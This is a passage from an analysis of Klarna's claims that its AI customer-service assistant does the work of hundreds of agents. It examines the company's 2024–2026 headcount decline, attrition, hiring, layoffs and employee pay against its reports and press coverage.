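Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted to cost containment", and that customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna said in its report for the first quarter of 2025 that satisfaction had not dropped after the assistant's launch. Both can be true, because an average over millions of simple questions can hide poor results on the difficult ones.

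It is unclear whether the new agents are employees or contractors. CX Dive calls them "Klarna-hired" and contrasts them with agents from outside contractors, which suggests a direct relationship with Klarna. The comparison with Uber, whose drivers in many countries are self-employed, suggests freelance work. Employees would count towards the headcount and be an exception to the hiring freeze, while freelancers would not be in the headcount, like the agents they replace. Siemiatkowski told investors in November 2025 that he didn't think hiring was the right approach, except perhaps a little here and there, so either the new agents are few or Klarna doesn't count them as staff.

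CX Today, citing Business Insider's interviews with three employees, reported in 2025 that Klarna had also moved staff from its marketing, engineering and legal teams into customer service. The moves increased the number of employees answering customers without changing the headcount.

### From 700 to 853

Siemiatkowski raised the estimate of the assistant's work to that of about 800 people in May 2025. On Klarna's earnings call that November, he raised it again to 853 "full time jobs" and put the saving at $60 million.

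The increase is hard to reconcile with the number of conversations. In the interview excerpted by OODA Loop, Siemiatkowski said the assistant handled about 1.3 million errands a month, equal to the work of 800 people. That is about 1,600 per person, half the rate implied by the February 2024 figures. At the old rate, 1.3 million would equal the work of only about 400 agents. An "errand" may include several conversations, the assistant may now handle questions that take longer, or Klarna may have changed how it calculates the equivalent number of agents.

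The $60 million figure has a similar problem, because Siemiatkowski didn't say what period it covered. Saving $40 million a year from February 2024 would have totaled more than $60 million by the autumn of 2025, so the new figure may be a running total rather than a higher yearly saving.

Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose to $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, from $42 million a year earlier, CX Dive reported. Revenue grew faster, by 26%, so these costs fell from about 5.9% of revenue to 5.5%. These figures are compatible with a real but modest saving.

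No later estimate seems to have replaced the 853. *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), Klarna's press release of 17 November, announced a "Klarna AI-assistant" for WhatsApp and iMessage. Despite the name, the 853 does not refer to this product, which is a personal assistant that finds and buys products for shoppers.

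## What happened to headcount and pay in 2025 and 2026

Klarna's headcount fell 18% in 2025, the second full year of its hiring freeze, from 3,422 to 2,795. These year-end figures come from Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which covers Klarna Holding AB, the banking group below the listed company. The listed company employs slightly more people. Klarna announced in February 2026 that its headcount had fallen 49% since the end of 2022, which implies about 2,820 employees, and Morningstar's undated company profile, *Klarna Group PLC*, lists 2,831.

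### The headcount against a projection

The table compares Klarna's later headcounts with the no-hiring projection, which starts at 3,800 employees in August 2024 and falls 20% a year. For "autumn 2025", the table uses the end of September.

| Date | Projected headcount | Actual headcount | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 3,530 | 3,422 | About 110 fewer |
| Autumn 2025 | 2,980 | 2,907 | About 70 fewer |
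| End of 2025 | 2,820 | 2,795 | About 25 fewer |

The fit is close, with the widest gap at the end of 2024. The sale of Klarna Checkout may explain some of that gap, since it closed on 1 October 2024, between the August and December counts.

The fit is also partly luck, because departures ran a little above Siemiatkowski's 20% and hiring a little above zero, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. Klarna reports that 740 employees left in 2025, or 22% of the 3,367 it had at the start of the year, though the same report elsewhere gives the starting figure as 3,422. If nobody had joined, between 2,627 and 2,682 people would have remained in December. Klarna had 2,795, so it must have hired between 113 and 168 people, or roughly one for every four to seven who left.

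Klarna doesn't seem to have replaced departing employees with consultants, whom it counts separately. The number of consultants fell from 419 to 354 over the year. The combined number of employees and consultants fell by 18%, the same percentage as for employees alone.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner. A company profile attached to one of Klarna's press releases gives a round, undated figure of 2,500 employees. The accounts for the first half of the year contain a better clue, the number of restricted share units that employees forfeited. These units become shares only if the employee stays for a set time, and people who leave lose the units they are still waiting for. Between January and June, employees forfeited 1.4 million of the 14.6 million units in the older of Klarna's two programmes and 99,000 of the 999,000 in the newer one (Klarna, 2026).

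Both come to about 10% in six months, or roughly 20% a year. The figure is based on units rather than people, so a few senior leavers with large awards could distort it, but it suggests that employees were still leaving at about the usual pace. If 10% of 2,831 people left and Klarna hired nobody, about 2,550 would have remained at the end of June 2026, compared with 2,520 in the projection.

### Who left

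A close fit does not show that everybody left by choice. If 15% of employees resigned each year and Klarna dismissed another 5%, the headcount would follow the same curve. The total of 740 departures in 2025 includes people who left for any reason. Klarna lists "voluntary attrition" among the data it uses to review its pay programme, but the turnover table doesn't report it separately.

Whether resignations alone explain the 2025 departures depends on which of Siemiatkowski's attrition estimates is used. At 20%, about 673 people would have resigned, and the other 67 departures are few enough to be ordinary variation. At 15%, the lower end of the range he gave in May 2025, only 505 would have resigned, and 235 departures would need another explanation. Klarna's published severance figures show two recipients in 2024 and none in 2025, but they cover only top management and staff whose work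 materially affects the bank's risks.

The fit is equally weak evidence that AI was the cause. Klarna can show that it coped with fewer employees. According to Klarna, revenue grew 104% between the fourth quarters of 2022 and 2025, while operating expenses fell 8%. Those figures make it hard to argue that Klarna badly needed the people who left, but they don't show whether AI took over the work or Klarna had too many employees in the first place.

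In 2024 a spokesperson said the reductions would be even across Klarna's sites. They were roughly even in its two largest countries, Sweden and Germany, where average staffing fell by about 20% and 19% in 2025. But it fell by 27% in the United States, 28% in Britain and only 7% in Italy. One would expect such differences if employees were mostly deciding for themselves when to leave.

The differences by age are larger. The number of employees aged 30 or under fell by 39% in 2025, from 775 to 474, while the number aged 31 to 50 fell by 13%. Some of the younger group turned 31. New recruits would normally have replaced them, so the people who lost most from the freeze may be young applicants who never worked at Klarna.

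Two of Klarna's most senior managers are also leaving. *Klarna announces exec departures, lowers outlook* (Pizzolato, 2026) reported in August that the finance chief, Niclas Neglén, would step down at the start of 2027 and that the marketing chief, David Sandström, would leave after nine years at the company. Klarna said it would look for a finance chief based in the United States, which is its largest market by revenue and where its shares trade. On 12 November Klarna (2026) named Chris Koegel to the post. So the rule against replacing people who leave does not extend to the finance chief, as one would expect at a listed bank.

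### Siemiatkowski's forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Siemiatkowski told CNBC in May 2025 that Klarna's workforce had shrunk by about 40%, partly because of AI, according to 新浪网's *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026), a repost of a Chinese news brief from the time. He was probably comparing the 5,527 employees at the end of 2022 with the 3,422 at the end of 2024, a fall of 38%. That period includes the 2023 transfers to suppliers.

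Siemiatkowski returned to the subject in February 2026 on *20VC*, a venture capital podcast. According to *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026), he expected headcount to fall from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 and did not foresee layoffs. He again put natural attrition at about 20% a year. He said Klarna was not hiring because of AI's progress: "I know we can ship all these things on the existing organization." He made an exception for employees who deal with retailers, such as those in Portland who work with Nike, because he thought a human connection would remain vital in that work.

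The forecast decline is slower than his own attrition rate implies. If 20% of 3,000 people leave each year and nobody replaces them, 2,400 remain after one year and 1,920 after two. Klarna would fall below 2,000 around the end of 2027 and to about 1,000 by the end of 2030. To reach 2,000 in 2030, it would need to shrink by only 8 to 10% a year.

Siemiatkowski may only have been cautious in saying "fewer than 2,000", since that would also be true of 1,000. Otherwise, the forecast allows for considerable hiring, fewer departures, or both. If 20% of employees kept leaving, Klarna could replace about half of them and still reach the target. That would be a much looser policy than the one he described in 2024, when he said Klarna would recruit only engineers. Fewer departures are also plausible, since people tend to stay in their jobs when other companies are also hiring less.

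### Whether Klarna halved its workforce without layoffs

In November 2025 Shibu wrote in *Entrepreneur*, an American business magazine, that Klarna had halved its headcount in three years through attrition and a hiring freeze. Three months later, the magazine's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reported that the workforce had shrunk by roughly half since 2022, from around 7,000 to 3,000, but through layoffs as well as attrition.

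The difference comes from the starting points. Three years before November 2025, Klarna had already completed both of its 2022 rounds of layoffs. Headcount fell 47%, from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 2,907. Attrition explains most of that fall, but transfers to suppliers account for between 20% and nearly 30% of it.

Klarna's headcount has fallen 61% from about 7,400 in the spring of 2022, but not without layoffs. The company cut about 800 jobs in 2022 and moved 500 to 750 to suppliers in 2023. These decisions about particular jobs account for 35 to 42% of the 3,700 jobs Klarna had to lose to halve its workforce. The claim that it shrank through attrition works best for the period since the end of 2023, in which headcount fell 36%, from 4,352 to 2,795.

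### Average pay and the total wage bill

Klarna's average compensation per employee rose 61%, from $126,000 in 2022 to $203,000 in 2025. These figures include employment taxes and pension contributions, so they are higher than what employees see on their payslips. On the podcast in February 2026, Siemiatkowski put the increase at nearly 50%, and Munis wrote that higher profits had made it possible. Higher profits are a doubtful explanation for 2025, when Klarna Holding made a net loss of 1.3 billion kronor after a profit of 0.3 billion the year before. The money more likely came from employing fewer people.

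Multiplying average compensation by headcount gives a rough total cost of $696 million in 2022 (5,527 employees at $126,000) and $590 million in 2025 (2,907 employees at $203,000), a 15% drop. On these figures, Klarna kept the promise of "less total labor cost, higher cost per individual". If average compensation had stayed at $126,000, the smaller workforce would have cost $366 million, or $330 million less than in 2022. About two-thirds of that potential saving went to higher average compensation, and the company kept the other third.

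The calculation probably understates how much the total fell, because Klarna had far more than 5,527 employees for most of 2022. It also doesn't match the accounts very well. Klarna Holding's staff costs in 2025 were 4,781 million kronor, or $488 million, about $100 million less than the estimate. This conversion uses 9.8 kronor to the dollar, the rate implied by the figures Klarna gives in both currencies for that year's sales through its network. The $203,000 may include share awards or parent company employees that Klarna Holding's figure leaves out.

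The accounts are more useful for comparing 2024 with 2025 because they separate the board's and chief executive's pay from everyone else's.

| Klarna Holding | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average full-time equivalents | 3,778 | 3,028 | −20% |
| Total staff costs, million kronor | 5,235 | 4,781 | −9% |
| Staff costs per full-time equivalent, kronor | 1,386,000 | 1,579,000 | +14% |
| Pay of the board and chief executive, million kronor | 282 | 605 | +115% |
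| Pay of all other employees, million kronor | 3,788 | 3,199 | −16% |
| The same per full-time equivalent, kronor | 1,003,000 | 1,056,000 | +5% |

In October 2025 Siemiatkowski said that total wage costs would stay flat, which is more generous to employees than the shrinking total he had promised in 2024. Staff costs fell by 9% in kronor but were almost flat in dollars, going from $495 million in 2024 to $488 million in 2025, because the dollar fell from about 10.6 kronor to 9.8.

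The weaker dollar also affects the average. It raised the dollar value of an unchanged Swedish salary by about 8% in 2025. Its effect over the whole period since 2022 is much smaller, perhaps 3 percentage points of the 61%, because the dollar averaged only about 10.1 kronor in 2022.

### Who got the increase

Staff costs per full-time equivalent rose by 14% in 2025, but pay per head for people not on the board rose by only 5%. Most of the difference comes from Siemiatkowski and two other executives, David Fock and Camilla Giesecke. The three have made up Klarna Holding's board since October 2024. The comparison is a little unfair, because Fock and Giesecke were on the board for only part of 2024. Counting the pay Fock and Giesecke received as board members with everyone else's in both years turns the 5% into 10%, though much of that increase is the value of their share options.

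Siemiatkowski's pay rose from 256 million to 442 million kronor. Only 35 million was cash, and nearly all the rest was the estimated value of share awards on the day he received them. The options he received in 2025 let him buy shares at an average of $91.80. Klarna's shares closed at $13.63 on 16 November 2026, according to Dagens PS's *Klarna-chefen oroas inte av honungsfällorna* (2026), so those options would be worth nothing if he had to use them now. They still count as a cost in the accounts and raise average pay.

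Even the 5% doesn't measure raises, because the average also goes up when lower-paid employees leave and nobody replaces them. It is hard to say how much this mattered in 2025. Klarna reports that engineers make up a growing share of its staff, which should have raised the average, as should the sharp fall in employees under 31, since younger people usually earn less. But the number of managers fell by 29% in 2025, compared with 14% for other employees, which should have lowered it. More than half of the staff work outside Sweden, and the krona figures may slightly understate their raises because the krona gained value.

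A typical employee earns much less than $203,000. Klarna reports that its highest-paid person received 467 times the median pay. If that person is Siemiatkowski, who received 442 million kronor, the median was about 947,000 kronor, or $97,000. The $203,000 figure includes employment taxes, so the two are not fully comparable, but the gap is too wide for taxes alone to explain.

The best test of the pay promise would be to track pay for the same jobs over time. Klarna could do this because it assigns employees to fixed compensation groups by level, skills and location, and pays everyone in a group the same. It publishes the groups only internally.

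Siemiatkowski had promised that employees would see the gains in equity as well as cash, but Klarna's shares have lost about two-thirds of their value since the company sold them at $40 in its September 2025 listing. The restricted share units that employees were still waiting for in June 2026 were worth about $89 million when Klarna granted them, and would be worth about $52 million at the November price.

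In the first half of 2026, Klarna gave employees about 437,000 shares with no waiting period, and 319,000 of them went to the management team. Employees also received about 445,000 new restricted share units, worth $6.6 million at the time, or roughly $2,500 per employee.
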